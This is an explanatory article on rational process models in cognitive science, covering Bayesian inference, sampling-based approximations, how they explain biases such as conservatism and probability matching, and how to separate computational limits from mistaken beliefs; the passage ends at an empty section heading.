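# Rational process models: explaining cognitive biases as side effects of approximate inference

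## What a rational process model is

A rational process model is a theory about how people reason under uncertainty. It proposes that people approximate the answer probability theory prescribes, using an algorithm simple enough to run with limited time and memory. The algorithm usually considers a few randomly chosen possibilities instead of all of them. Cognitive scientists use these models mainly to explain errors. An algorithm that stops early makes predictable errors, and people may make the same errors because they are running it.

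The approach responds to the puzzling success of models that assume ideal probabilistic reasoning, which predict average human behaviour well in many tasks. In *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006) asked 350 undergraduates questions such as how much a film would earn in total if it had taken $10 million so far, or how long a poem was if a friend's favourite line was line 5. They compared the students' median answers with the best possible answers, which they calculated from real records, including the grosses of 5,302 films. They could not tell the two apart for life spans, film running times, film grosses, poem lengths and terms in the US House of Representatives, even though they had not adjusted the model to fit the students' answers. The match is more impressive because the best guess takes a different form in different domains. A film that has earned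 $40 million should end near $60 million, and one with $6 million near $9 million, whereas a sensible guess for a man's life span stays at about 75 years whether he is 18 or 51. The students did guess too high for the reigns of pharaohs, apparently because they overestimated how long pharaohs generally ruled.

Yet people also break elementary rules of probability. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described Linda, an outspoken 31-year-old who had studied philosophy and was deeply concerned about discrimination, and asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. In the version of the experiment that Charness, Karni and Levin (2010) recount, 85 percent chose the feminist bank teller. That option cannot be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman found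 the same error when they asked people to estimate how many words of a certain form would appear in four pages of a novel. One group estimated the number of seven-letter words ending in -ing, and another the number of seven-letter words with n as the sixth letter. The median estimates were 13.4 and 4.7, even though every seven-letter word ending in -ing has n as its sixth letter.

Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, call this an apparent paradox: Bayesian models succeed in fields from perception to motor control, yet people's probability judgments, which seem to be the basic element of any such model, are systematically biased. Part of the conflict comes from comparing different tasks. According to the entry on Bayesian models in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the experiments on bias asked people for explicit probabilities, while Bayesian modellers have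 mostly asked simpler questions, such as whether an object belongs to a category. The good results may also overstate how well individuals reason. Each student in the 2006 study made a single prediction per phenomenon, so the match holds for the median of a group, and Mozer, Pashler and Homaei (2008) asked in a follow-up whether it reflected "the wisdom of individuals or crowds". If each student recalled only a couple of films, the group's median might still be accurate without any student reasoning well. Marcus and Davis (2013), in *How Robust Are Probabilistic Models of Higher-Level Cognition?*, make the harsher criticism that post hoc practices lie behind the successes. But these objections don't explain away the Linda result, and a theory of reasoning has to account for both the successes and the biases.

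### Bayes' rule and levels of explanation

The "Bayesian" in these models refers to Bayes' rule, which fixes how far a reasoner should believe a hypothesis h after seeing data d:

P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / Σ P(d | h′) × P(h′)

Here P(h) is the prior probability, the degree of belief in h before seeing the data, and P(d | h) is the likelihood, the probability of seeing those data if h were true. Dividing by the sum over every hypothesis h′ under consideration makes the posterior probabilities add up to 1.

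In the encyclopedia's example, a person looks out of the window in summer and sees grey clouds. Suppose that out of every 100 summer days, 80 are sunny, 19 are rainy and 1 has a forest fire nearby. Suppose also that grey clouds appear on 10 percent of the sunny days and 80 percent of the other days.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of grey clouds | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.080 | 0.33 |
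| Rain | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.152 | 0.63 |
| Fire | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.008 | 0.03 |

The products sum to 0.24, and dividing each by that sum gives the last column, the posterior distribution. Rain has the highest posterior probability because it is fairly common and explains the clouds well. Fire explains them equally well but is so rare that its posterior probability stays low. The priors and likelihoods form a generative model, a probabilistic description of how the observed data could have arisen. The ideal model combines a generative model with exact use of Bayes' rule and no limit on computation.

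An ideal model describes what a reasoner should conclude, but not how they reach that conclusion. The vision scientist David Marr separated these two questions in 1982, and *Rational Use of Cognitive Resources* (Griffiths, Lieder and Goodman, 2015) builds on his division. Marr's computational level describes the problem and its ideal solution, the algorithmic level describes the steps that carry out the solution, and the implementation level describes the hardware. *Rational approximations to rational models* (Sanborn, Griffiths and Navarro, 2010) compares this division to the study of bird flight, where aerodynamics explains the shape of a wing and anatomy explains how muscle and bone move it.

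In 1990, the psychologist John Anderson turned the computational level into a working method called rational analysis. The analyst specifies the goals of a cognitive system, models the environment it is adapted to, makes minimal assumptions about computational limits, derives the best behaviour under those assumptions and compares it with the data. If the predictions are wrong, the analyst repeats the process. Griffiths and colleagues propose leaving the computational limits out of this procedure and adding them later, as a separate stage. If the limits are built in from the start, researchers cannot compare people with the unconstrained ideal or try out different limits on the same ideal.

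### Why exact inference is out of reach

Three hypotheses about the weather are easy to enumerate, but Anderson's own model of how people learn categories addresses a richer problem. A learner sorts objects into clusters and uses the clusters to predict the features or label of a new object. Since the learner cannot be sure which clustering is correct, the ideal prediction averages the predictions from every possible clustering, weighting each by that clustering's posterior probability.

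Two objects can go together or apart. Three objects allow five groupings: all together, all separate, or any one of the three on its own with the other two paired. The count for one object, two objects and so on runs 1, 2, 5, 15, 52, 203, 877, 4,140, 21,147, and for ten objects it is 115,975. Sixteen objects, the number in one of the experiments that Sanborn and colleagues model, allow more than ten billion. A learner who meets the objects one at a time would also have to revise the whole distribution with each arrival. Critics of Bayesian models have long pressed this point: nobody carries out such a sum while learning what counts as a chair. (Theorists still dispute whether approximation really escapes the difficulty.)

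Anderson knew this and gave his model a shortcut. It places each new object in whichever cluster is most probable at that moment and never moves it again, so it carries only one grouping forward. This takes little computation, but Sanborn and colleagues point out that the shortcut is extremely sensitive to the order of the objects, while the underlying statistical model gives the same answer for any order. When the combination matched or failed to match human data, it was hard to tell whether the statistical model or the shortcut was responsible.

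### Working from samples

Statisticians and computer scientists face the same explosion, and one of their standard remedies is the Monte Carlo principle, which replaces a calculation over a whole distribution with the same calculation over samples from it. In the weather example, the posterior amounts to a bag of 30 slips, with 19 marked "rain", 10 "sun" and 1 "fire". Someone who could not calculate the chance of rain could estimate it by drawing slips, putting each one back, and counting the share marked "rain". With 10 draws the estimate typically misses the true 63 percent by about 15 percentage points, and with 1,000 draws by about 1.5, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. Zhu and colleagues cite an estimate by Jacob Bernoulli, one of the founders of probability theory, that more than 25,000 samples are needed for the odds to be 1,000 to 1 that an estimated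 probability is within 0.02 of the true value.

Drawing samples in proportion to their posterior probability already requires the posterior. Many Monte Carlo methods are designed to avoid this problem. In Markov chain Monte Carlo, each sample is a random modification of the last, while a particle filter carries a small set of hypotheses from one observation to the next. Importance sampling is the easiest to follow by hand. It draws samples from a convenient distribution, often the prior, and weights each one to correct for the difference between that distribution and the posterior. When the samples come from the prior, the weight is the likelihood.

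The person at the window might recall past summer days at random and weight each by how well it would explain grey clouds, with 0.1 for a sunny day and 0.8 for a rainy or smoky one. A hundred typical days would include 80 sunny ones with a total weight of 8, 19 rainy ones with 15.2 and one fire with 0.8. Rain's share is 15.2 out of 24, or 63 percent, which matches Bayes' rule. But a person who recalls only one day becomes certain that today is the same kind of day, whatever its weight, because that day is the whole sample. Across many such people, the average belief in rain is just the prior, 19 percent. With five recalled days, the average rises to about 47 percent, still well below 63, partly because a third of people will have recalled only sunny days.

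This toy case illustrates the idea of a rational process model. The people have accurate beliefs about the weather and weigh the evidence correctly, yet as a group they respond too little to the clouds. Experimenters in the 1960s reported a similar error, which they called conservatism. People revised their beliefs in the right direction, but by less than Bayes' rule prescribes. The toy case does not establish that people recall five days, or that this sort of recall caused the 1960s results. The bias also depends on the algorithm. If people drew directly from the bag of slips, their individual estimates would be just as noisy but the average would be correct, so using few samples can produce noise without bias.

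Sampling also has precedents in psychology. Sanborn and colleagues note that theories of choice and estimation had long assumed that people draw samples from memory or from internal distributions. Importance sampling involves the same basic computations as exemplar models, an established family of theories in which people store examples and judge new cases by their similarity to them.

### The 2010 definition and its neighbours

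Sanborn and colleagues introduced the term "rational process model" in their 2010 article on categorisation. They meant models that are equivalent to the ideal model when processing resources are unlimited and that yield "fast, simple heuristics when computational resources are scarce". The window-gazer with endless memories is an example of the unlimited case, and the one with a single memory is an example of the scarce case.

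Researchers have since used the term more loosely. Griffiths and colleagues say that Anderson's shortcut could count as a rational process model, even though it isn't guaranteed to reach the ideal however long it runs. Sanborn (2015), in *Types of approximation for probabilistic cognition*, extends the label to variational methods, which replace the posterior with the closest member of a simpler family of distributions, such as one that treats related variables as independent. These methods can be very fast, but the simplification leaves an error that more computation cannot remove. In this broader sense, a rational process model is an algorithm that approximates the ideal model and is proposed as a description of how people reason. This sense is the more useful one, provided one remembers that only some of these algorithms converge on the ideal.

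Tversky and Kahneman's heuristics and biases research programme explains many of the same errors differently. They propose that people judge Linda by her resemblance to a stereotype, and judge the frequency of words by how easily examples come to mind. Probability theory is their standard for identifying mistakes and plays no part in how people reach the judgment. A rational process model instead derives the shortcut from probability theory, as a way to approximate the ideal answer. When Tversky and Kahneman gave students 60 seconds to list words, the students produced an average of 6.4 ending in -ing and 2.9 with n in sixth place. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as sampling from memory, with -ing as the better starting cue. In *Probabilistic Biases Meet the Bayesian Brain*, Chater and colleagues (2020) similarly hope for an integrated explanation of the classic heuristics. The two accounts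 still differ on the effect of further thought. More samples should bring a sampler closer to the ideal answer, but there is no reason to expect a judgment of resemblance to turn into a probability, however long someone spends on it.

A purely Bayesian model has the opposite problem. A modeller can explain odd behaviour by giving people unusual priors, and often that is the right explanation, as with the pharaohs. But no prior can make someone more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, because under any probability distribution, two things can't be more likely to be true together than either is alone. If people who judge the feminist bank teller more probable mean by "probable" what the experimenter means, something other than their priors has to explain their judgement.

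Resource-rational analysis is the most closely related approach, and writers often treat the two as the same. Griffiths and colleagues describe the rationality of a rational process model as weak, meaning that the algorithm counts as rational because it is derived from an ideal solution. In resource-rational analysis, the algorithm must also be optimal. The analyst defines a family of algorithms, assigns a penalty to each operation, and looks for the algorithm with the greatest expected benefit after subtracting the penalties. A modeller can conclude that people behave as if they recalled five summer days without deciding whether five is a good number, but a resource-rational analyst has to show that recalling a sixth would not help enough to justify the effort.

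### The order of work

To build a rational process model, the modeller first specifies the ideal inference, because a bias is a departure from it. If the modeller misstates what people believe, the model will attribute errors caused by mistaken beliefs to limited computation. The modeller then chooses an algorithm. The 2024 textbook *Bayesian Models of Cognition* advises asking at this point whether the algorithm's components agree with what psychologists already know about cognitive processes. Finally, the modeller fixes the algorithm's limits, such as the number of samples or the starting point, and derives the errors that follow, as with the 19 and 47 percent above.

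Those errors have to be tested against data and compared with what rival algorithms predict. Researchers on the University of Warwick's *SAMPLING* project observe that different authors have explained different biases with different algorithms, and that existing data did not distinguish between them. Anderson's instruction to repeat the process when predictions fail has no stopping rule, so a modeller with enough algorithms to choose from may fit almost anything. It is worth judging what the explanation implies about human rationality only after such tests. Even then, showing that an algorithm would be perfect with endless samples settles little, because it may serve people badly with the few they have time to draw.

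## Telling limited computation apart from mistaken beliefs

People's answers may depart from the ideal because limited computation leads them to work out the answer only approximately, even with the right beliefs and the right task in mind. But they may also hold beliefs the modeller did not expect, have a different task in mind, or reach the right answer and make an error in reporting it. To support a rational process model, researchers have to show that belief and response errors cannot explain the data just as well.

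### Stating the ideal

To define the ideal model, the modeller has to choose a prior and a likelihood, and also decide what information people have and what counts as a good answer.

Suppose buses reach a stop at random, once every 20 minutes on average. An experimenter shows people some past waiting times, asks how long they should expect to wait, and treats the mean, 20 minutes, as the ideal answer. But random arrivals produce many short waits and a few very long ones, so the median wait is about 14 minutes. The mean minimizes the average squared error, while the median minimizes the average absolute error. A person who answers 14 may therefore have accurate beliefs but a different loss function (the rule for how much each error counts) from the one the experimenter assumed.

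The modeller must also choose whose prior to use. Griffiths and Tenenbaum took theirs from records of films and life spans, so a false belief, like the one about pharaohs, appeared as a departure from the ideal. To isolate the effects of computation, the modeller must compare people's judgments with what exact inference would give from their own beliefs, which are harder to measure than the quantities in such records.

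### One wrong answer, four explanations

Suppose now that everyone understands that the experimenter wants the mean, and the average answer is still 14. People respond by moving a slider, which stands at 10 when the question appears. Perhaps they believe 14, because they are used to a faster service and have combined that experience correctly with the records. Or perhaps they start at 10, move towards 20 and stop after 40 percent of the distance:

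10 + 0.4 × (20 − 10) = 14

The answers so far fit both explanations, but the experimenter can tell them apart by changing where the slider starts. If it starts at 30, people who believe the answer is 14 should still answer 14, while people who stop early should answer 30 + 0.4 × (20 − 30) = 26.

An average of 26 would rule out a fixed belief in 14, but it would not establish that people stop early. They might take the slider's position as a hint about the bus service and give it 60 percent of the weight, with 40 percent for their own estimate of 20. This would also produce 14 and 26, but because of what people believe, since a Bayesian who thought the experimenter had placed the slider sensibly would do something similar. The averages would also be 14 and 26 if 60 percent of the participants clicked through without touching the slider and the rest answered 20.

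| Explanation | Slider at 10 | Slider at 30 | Slider at 10, twice the time | Individual answers, slider at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People believe 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 | Near 14 |
| People stop after 40% of the distance | 14 | 26 | 18 | Near 14 |
| People treat the slider as a hint | 14 | 26 | 14 | Near 14 |
| 60% leave the slider alone | 14 | 26 | 14 | 10 or 20 |

The fourth column assumes that people cover twice the distance in twice the time. Under that assumption, giving people more time distinguishes those who stop adjusting early from those who take the slider's starting position as a hint. The individual answers show who never moved the slider. The experimenter could also set the slider by spinning a wheel in front of the participants, which should make its starting position a poor hint.

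Ordinary response noise, with errors equally likely in either direction, would have left the average at 20. Response errors cause bias when they are lopsided, as with the untouched slider. They are also lopsided near the end of a scale, because someone who knows that a chance is 1 percent can err only slightly downwards but a long way upwards.

### Signs of a process effect

The slider test works because the ideal model's answer doesn't depend on where the slider starts. The same reasoning applies to other changes that leave the evidence and the task the same. If people's answers shift after such a change, the way they compute is a plausible cause. Each test can mislead, though, usually because the change does alter the evidence or the task.

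The most obvious test is to vary how much time people have. Exact inference gives the same result however long it takes, so a bias that shrinks as people think for longer suggests that the computation was unfinished. But more time often gives people more information as well. Hahn, Wang and Wei (2026), in *Identifiability of Bayesian models of perception*, reanalysed an experiment in which people saw a striped patch for between 20 and 1,000 milliseconds and then reproduced its orientation. A shorter glimpse gives noisier evidence, which should make an ideal observer rely more on the prior, so the bias would change with viewing time even if every computation were exact. Experimenters can give everyone the same glimpse and vary only the time for thinking, but people's memory of the glimpse may then fade as they think. Tight deadlines also cause careless errors.

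Raising the stakes also gives people no new evidence, so if they get closer to the ideal when accuracy pays, they had probably been saving effort. Researchers on anchoring, the pull of a starting number on an estimate, have relied heavily on this test. But a payment scheme is also a loss function, so it can change the ideal answer. If buses arrive at random, for example, a prize for naming the exact minute of the next bus would make the first minute the best answer, because it is the most likely. If money makes no difference, limited computation is still possible, since people may already be doing all they can.

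If a change of wording changes people's judgments, that counts as evidence of limited computation, because two descriptions of the same event must have the same probability. But speakers choose their words for reasons, and listeners know this. Someone who calls a glass half empty has probably watched it go down, so a listener who reacts differently to "half full" may be using real evidence.

Order effects can also come from either limited computation or a belief about the world. If the order of observations carries no information, the ideal model gives the same answer for every order, but the answer from Anderson's shortcut for learning categories depends on the order. A person who thinks the world is changing, however, should give recent observations more weight. If a bus company has just changed its timetable, for example, last week's buses are a better guide than last year's.

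The remaining sign of limited computation is that a person's answer varies when they are asked the same question twice. Exact inference from the same information has to produce the same answer, but someone who recalls five random summer days will recall a different five next time. Answers can also vary because the person's hand is unsteady or because they learned something in between. Asking many people once is a poor substitute, because lasting differences in belief also make answers vary. Separating sampling noise from response noise requires further measurements.

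A modeller can run a related check without participants by comparing an algorithm's predictions with the full posterior. Sanborn and colleagues did this for several algorithms applied to the same statistical model of categories, and also compared the results with human data. Predictions that also appear in the full posterior come from the statistical model, while those that appear under only one algorithm come from that algorithm.

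### The trouble with a free prior

Even good experiments prove little if the modeller can choose the prior after seeing the answers. In the weather example, people who recalled five summer days put the chance of rain at 47 percent on average, instead of 63. Someone who used Bayes' rule exactly but thought only 11 summer days in 100 were rainy, instead of 19, would also say 47 percent. For almost any single judgment, a modeller can find a prior that makes it exactly right.

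Researchers can separate the two explanations by testing whether the same prior also predicts people's answers to a different question. If the experimenter asks how often it rains in summer, the person with the odd prior should say 11 percent, while the people recalling days should say 19 percent on average. Oaksford and Chater took a similar approach in the 1990s. They explained errors in a logic task by supposing that people expect any given property to be rare, then ran further experiments to check that people did expect this.

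Asking people directly for their priors can produce misleading answers. As *PriorProbe* (2026) points out, the probabilities people state are often incoherent and subject to reporting biases. Stating a prior also requires a judgment, so the process under investigation may have distorted it.

Critics suspect that Bayesian modellers have used this freedom to protect the idea that people are optimal. Rahnev and Denison (2018) observe that some papers on perception have explained apparently suboptimal behaviour as optimal. One of their examples is a 2002 account of motion illusions, which treats the illusions as the best inferences available to someone who expects things to move slowly. Many Bayesians reply that they use the ideal as a tool and don't claim that people reach it, but Bowers and Davis (2012) answer that these researchers often appear to claim optimality.

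Tauber, Navarro, Perfors and Steyvers (2017), in *Bayesian models of cognition revisited*, propose separating the use of Bayesian models to claim that people are optimal from their use to describe what people assume. The first use requires a standard fixed independently of people's answers. For the second, a modeller can estimate the priors from the answers and compare the resulting model with rivals using standard statistical methods, without making any claim about optimality. Marcus and Davis, who are much more critical of the Bayesian programme, agree that a probabilistic model isn't automatically a rational one.

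The proposal removes much confusion, and it makes free priors acceptable as long as nobody then cites the fit as evidence of rationality. But it does not separate belief from computation. If a descriptive model assumes exact inference, the estimated prior includes the effect of the algorithm. For the people recalling five days, the estimate would be that they believe it rains on 11 summer days in 100, when they actually believe it rains on 19.

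### Estimating beliefs and limits together

One next step is to estimate limited computation and mistaken beliefs together from the same behaviour. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) sets out a general framework for this, in which an agent can have biased knowledge of its environment and a limited capacity to process information. But even when a model includes both, the data may not be enough to distinguish them.

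The difficulty already appears in exact Bayesian models, before anyone adds a limit on computation. Suppose Ann and Ben judge the length of a line. Ann's prior has a spread of 4 centimetres around the typical length, and her eyesight is off by about 4 centimetres. For Ben both figures are 2. If these uncertainties follow bell curves, the ideal observer gives the evidence a weight of

w = σ₀² / (σ₀² + σ²)

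where σ₀ is the spread of the prior and σ is the sensory noise. For both of them w is one half, so their average answers are identical, halfway between the typical length and the true one. Ann's answers scatter by 2 centimetres and Ben's by only 1, which might seem to give them away. But if Ben's hand is unsteady enough to add response noise of 1.7 centimetres, his answers scatter by 2 as well. No number of trials with lines shown in this way would then separate them.

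Straub, Niehues and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors*, found this trade-off between the prior's spread and sensory noise in simulated data. When they fixed either one at its true value, they recovered the other much more accurately. An experimenter can do the equivalent by measuring a person's sensory noise in a separate task. A limit on computation makes the causes of a bias even harder to separate, because someone who starts at 10 and stops adjusting 40 percent of the way to 20 gives the same answer, 14, as someone who has a prior centred on 10 and gives evidence of 20 a weight of 0.4.

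The most encouraging result comes from Hahn and colleagues, though it concerns a different pair of unknowns, the prior and the loss function. They prove that at a single, small level of sensory noise, different loss functions fit equally well, each with its own matching prior. Data from two or more noise levels are usually enough to distinguish these combinations, because they predict different changes in bias as the noise grows. In simulations, going from one noise level to four could help more than doubling the number of trials. Varying the noise is not enough for some models, including a standard one for judging time intervals, where the experimenter would have to change the prior by exposing people to a new range of intervals.

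All of this assumes an ideal Bayesian observer. Hahn and colleagues suggest simulating data from the fitted model and checking whether it reproduces people's biases and variability. This check would catch some failures of the assumption, but a model with a flexible prior can also reproduce some biases that come from limited computation. A good fit may also reveal little about the prior. *Statistical validation and full-sphere extension of a Bayesian model* (2026), a study of how people locate sounds, simulated responses with known settings and tested how well those settings could be recovered. Response noise was recovered well, with a correlation of 0.97 between true and estimated values, but the width of the prior was recovered less reliably. The fitted models still closely matched the original localisation behaviour.

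In simulations for *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (2026), sensory noise and sensory bias could mostly be recovered when agents acted without error, but not when their actions were very noisy. When people only choose between two options, it is even harder to infer what they believe. Someone who thinks rain has a 63 percent chance and someone who thinks it has a 95 percent chance will both bet on rain. Occasional errors help here, because people should make more of them when the choice seems close. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) proves that an experimenter can then, in principle, recover beliefs by using priors very near 0 or 1. In practice, a Bayesian who responds noisily can still be hard to distinguish from a non-Bayesian who responds with little noise.

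Limits on computation are easier to detect when they produce a pattern that random noise would not. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, describe an agent in a maze that prefers an orange star to a blue one but heads for the blue star when the route to the orange one is hard to find. A limit on how far ahead the agent searches can explain this switch, but its goals and the length of the trip cannot, because the orange route has not become longer. The researchers simulated five agents that looked between 1 and 20 steps ahead, and recovered those limits almost perfectly. With a standard model that adds random noise to optimal choices, they found no significant differences between the agents.

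Their model predicted 44 percent of the agents' next moves, compared with 20 percent for the noise model. Jacob and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to mistaken estimates of the agents' goals, so even here they recovered only the computational limits well. They had also specified in the model which search procedure the agents used. With human players of chess and of a colour-naming game, the estimated limits correlated with skill and task difficulty, which is some evidence that the estimates reflect real limits. But these models estimate what people want and do not represent false beliefs about the world.

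*More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) comes closer to the question of belief. Its simulated agent sees an object in one room of a maze and then has to walk to the matching exit, but at every step it may forget what it saw. An agent with perfect memory goes straight to the exit. One with a 70 percent chance of forgetting goes back to check, and one that forgets at once guesses without looking. The paper's method estimated the rate of forgetting from 100 steps of behaviour, with an average error below 0.01, while also tracking what the agent believed at each step. In one run with a true rate of 0.4, a rate of 0.6 remained plausible for some time, because the two rates can lead to similar actions.

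In this design, though, forgetting causes every false belief. The agent and the researchers share a correct model of the maze, so the researchers don't have to work out whether the agent forgot the object or was wrong about the maze from the start. Earlier work by Kwon and colleagues (2020) made the opposite simplification by giving agents perfect memory and imperfect models of their environment. A proper test would vary both memory and the accuracy of the agent's model. It would also include a change that should affect only one of them, such as reminding the agent of the object to correct forgetting, or giving it a map to correct a mistaken model.

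## Choosing how many samples to draw

A theory that people reason by sampling is incomplete without the number of samples they draw, because that number determines how far their answers stray from the ideal. Experiments on everyday predictions, categories and repeated guesses suggest that people often draw only one or two. More samples would represent the posterior distribution better, but sampling takes time, and a simple calculation shows that people can often spend that time better on their next decision.

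### Evidence that people use few samples

If every student in the 2006 prediction study had used the full posterior to find the best answer, their answers to any one question would have been nearly identical, apart from slips in reporting. Griffiths and Tenenbaum compared only the median answers with the ideal, but Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014), in *One and Done?*, compared the whole spread. For a question such as how long a cake needs in total if it has already baked for 35 minutes, they checked whether the low, middle and high answers fell at the corresponding points of the posterior. Pooled over seven topics, the two distributions matched closely, although guesses about life spans were less spread out than the posterior. The students' answers looked as if each student had drawn one sample from the posterior and reported it.

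Differences in belief between students could produce the same spread, though. Experiments on categories are more informative, because they ask each person several questions that depend on the same belief. Suppose the evidence equally supports two rules, one that small objects belong to category A and one that red objects do. Half of a group will put a small blue object in A, and half will put a large red one there. If each person follows a single rule, everyone will put exactly one of the two objects in A. If people instead weigh both rules and have an independent 50 percent chance of choosing A for each object, a quarter will put both in A and a quarter will put neither there.

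Nosofsky, Palmeri and McKinley (1994) ran an experiment that allows this comparison. More than 100 people learned to sort nine objects into categories A and B, then classified seven new ones. As Vul and colleagues recount, a Bayesian model that averages over all possible rules predicted almost perfectly what share of people would put each object in A, but it poorly predicted any one person's set of seven answers. A model in which each person holds one rule, drawn with its posterior probability, explained 85 percent of the variation in how often each set of answers occurred. A model that matched every group average but treated a person's seven answers as unrelated explained only 24 percent.

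Vul and Pashler (2008) looked for evidence of sampling in one person's guesses. They asked people eight questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, and then unexpectedly asked for a second, different guess, either straight away or three weeks later. In *Measuring the crowd within again*, Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014) registered their plans and then repeated the experiment with psychology students. The table shows the mean squared error in each version. An error of 555 corresponds to missing by about 24 percentage points.

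| Experiment | People | First guess | Second guess | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, straight away | 255 | 555 | 638 | 508 |
| Original, three weeks later | 173 | 542 | 610 | 447 |
| Replication, straight away | 471 | 589 | 615 | 541 |
| Replication, three weeks later | 140 | 517 | 589 | 467 |

In all four cases, averaging a person's first guess with a worse second guess gave a better estimate than the first guess alone. That should not have happened if the person had already made the best use of what they knew, so the first guess left out something they knew. This holds even though the instruction to give a different guess forced people to vary their answers.

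However, the guesses were not independent samples. If people's uncertainty were well calibrated, averaging two independent samples would reduce the squared error by 25 percent. Half of a single sample's error comes from the randomness of the sample and half from uncertainty about the truth, and averaging two samples halves only the first part. Compared with a typical single guess, the reductions were 15 and 22 percent in the original experiment and 10 and 16 percent in the replication. People may reuse samples they remember, which would explain why people with less working memory gave less similar guesses in a study that Vul and colleagues cite. Forgetting over three weeks should then make averaging more useful, but the evidence is mixed. The delay significantly increased the benefit only relative to the first guess in the original experiment, and only relative to the second in the replication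 by Steegen and colleagues.

Reused samples are also hard to tell apart from mistaken beliefs. When Vul and colleagues asked people to estimate the price of an item, such as a diamond ring, several times, each person's estimates were much closer together than real prices are. They acknowledge that each person could have reused the same few samples or had a narrow and inaccurate idea of prices. They also don't think that people always use few samples. People seem to draw on much more of the posterior when they rate how likely something is, and they often come close to the ideal in simple perception and movement tasks.

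### How good a few samples are

Suppose a driver has to choose between a bridge and a tunnel on the way to the airport, and the driver's posterior probability that the bridge is faster is p = 0.7. An ideal reasoner always takes the bridge and is right 70 percent of the time. A sampler imagines the traffic k times, each time drawing from the posterior, and takes the route that wins more often. The majority favours the bridge with probability

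q = Σ C(k, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ᵏ⁻ʲ, summed over every j greater than k/2

where C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j samples out of k. With three samples, the bridge wins all three with probability 0.343 and exactly two with probability 0.441, so q is 0.784. The driver is right either by taking the bridge when it is faster or by taking the tunnel when that is faster:

accuracy = qp + (1 − q)(1 − p) = 0.784 × 0.7 + 0.216 × 0.3 = 0.61

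The driver doesn't know p before thinking about the traffic, so Vul and colleagues also average over every value of p, treating them all as equally likely. The last column gives the result.

| Samples | Chance of picking the likelier route, p = 0.7 | Accuracy, p = 0.7 | Accuracy averaged over p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (guessing) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
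| 5 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Exact inference | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

On average, a single sample closes two-thirds of the gap between guessing and exact inference. For odd k, the remaining shortfall in accuracy is 1/(4(k + 2)), or one-twelfth after one sample, one-twentieth after three and one-twenty-eighth after five. An even number of samples is no better than the odd number below it, because of ties. Further samples help much only when p is around 0.7. If the routes are about equally good, no number of samples makes the choice much better than a guess, and if one is almost certainly faster, the first sample will nearly always indicate it. Bernoulli's figure of 25,000 samples was for estimating a probability precisely, which is much harder than finding out which of two options is more likely.

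### Adding the cost of time

When a person faces many such choices in a row, thinking longer about each one leaves time for fewer choices. Suppose carrying out a choice takes 4 seconds, each sample takes half a second, and a correct choice earns one point. The table shows the person's expected points per hour, using the accuracies averaged over p.

| Samples per choice | Choices per hour | Points if errors cost nothing | Points if errors cost one point |
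|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 450 | 0 |
| 1 | 800 | 533 | 267 |
| 3 | 655 | 458 | 262 |
| 5 | 554 | 396 | 237 |

One sample is best under either payoff. Taking five samples improves each choice, but the person earns less than with one because they make far fewer choices.

The result depends on the ratio r between the time an action takes and the time a sample takes, which is 8 in this example. Relative to choosing without thought, k samples multiply the time per choice by 1 + k/r. When errors cost nothing, one sample therefore beats guessing if

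(2/3) / (1 + 1/r) > 1/2

which holds when r is greater than 3. Vul and colleagues give the threshold as 2, but their own assumption that all values of p are equally likely leads to 3. Below that, a person does best to guess as fast as possible. Above it, one sample remains the best fixed number until r reaches 39.

When an error loses as much as a correct choice gains, guessing gains nothing on average, so one sample is always better than none. Three samples become better than one when an action takes r = 9 times as long as a sample, which is close to the paper's figure of 10. Five become better than three at r = 25, and seven become better than five at r = 49. The best number therefore grows only with the square root of r, and is 31 even at r = 1,000.

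Nobody has measured r directly. Vul and colleagues think values near 10 are reasonable for laboratory tasks, because a trial lasts a few seconds and considering a hypothesis might take a few hundred milliseconds, but they call this speculation. Their argument shows that drawing very few samples can be a sensible policy, but it can't show that people draw so few for this reason.

### Probability matching

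Someone who relies on one sample will take the bridge on 70 percent of trips and the tunnel on the other 30. Psychologists call this pattern probability matching and have observed it for decades in experiments where people repeatedly predict which of two outcomes will come next. If a light comes on at the left 70 percent of the time, at random, the best policy is to predict left every time. People who match are right only 58 percent of the time instead of 70.

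A one-sample reasoner is thus systematically biased even though its samples come from the correct posterior. The ideal reasoner always picks the more likely option, so a sampler can err only by picking it too rarely. These errors don't cancel out on average, as errors in estimating a probability would.

Matching could also come from a mistaken belief about the sequence rather than from sampling. People who suspect a hidden pattern in the lights may switch sides while trying to work it out. To support the sampling account, researchers need evidence that people match less when they have more to gain from thinking longer.

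Vul and colleagues looked for this in 25 experiments from a review by Vulkan (2000). For each experiment they calculated how many cents per choice people would gain by always picking the likelier option instead of matching. They then estimated the number of samples behind people's choices from an exponent L, defined by

choice odds = (outcome odds)ᴸ

An L of 1 means exact matching, and at higher values people come closer to always choosing the likelier option. If the left light has a 70 percent chance and people choose it 85 percent of the time, L is about 2. The estimated number of samples rose with the gain at stake. The correlation between the logarithms of the two quantities was 0.61, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.28 to 0.81.

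This result is encouraging but doesn't follow from the calculation about time. If every gain and loss in an experiment doubles, the points per hour double for every number of samples, and the best number stays the same. Stakes affect the best number only if the current decision is worth more than the ones it delays, or if thinking has some further drawback, such as effort, that doesn't grow with the prizes. Both of the correlated quantities also depend on how predictable the outcome was, which could account for part of the correlation. An experiment that varied only the payment would be a better test.

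### Stopping rules and larger choices

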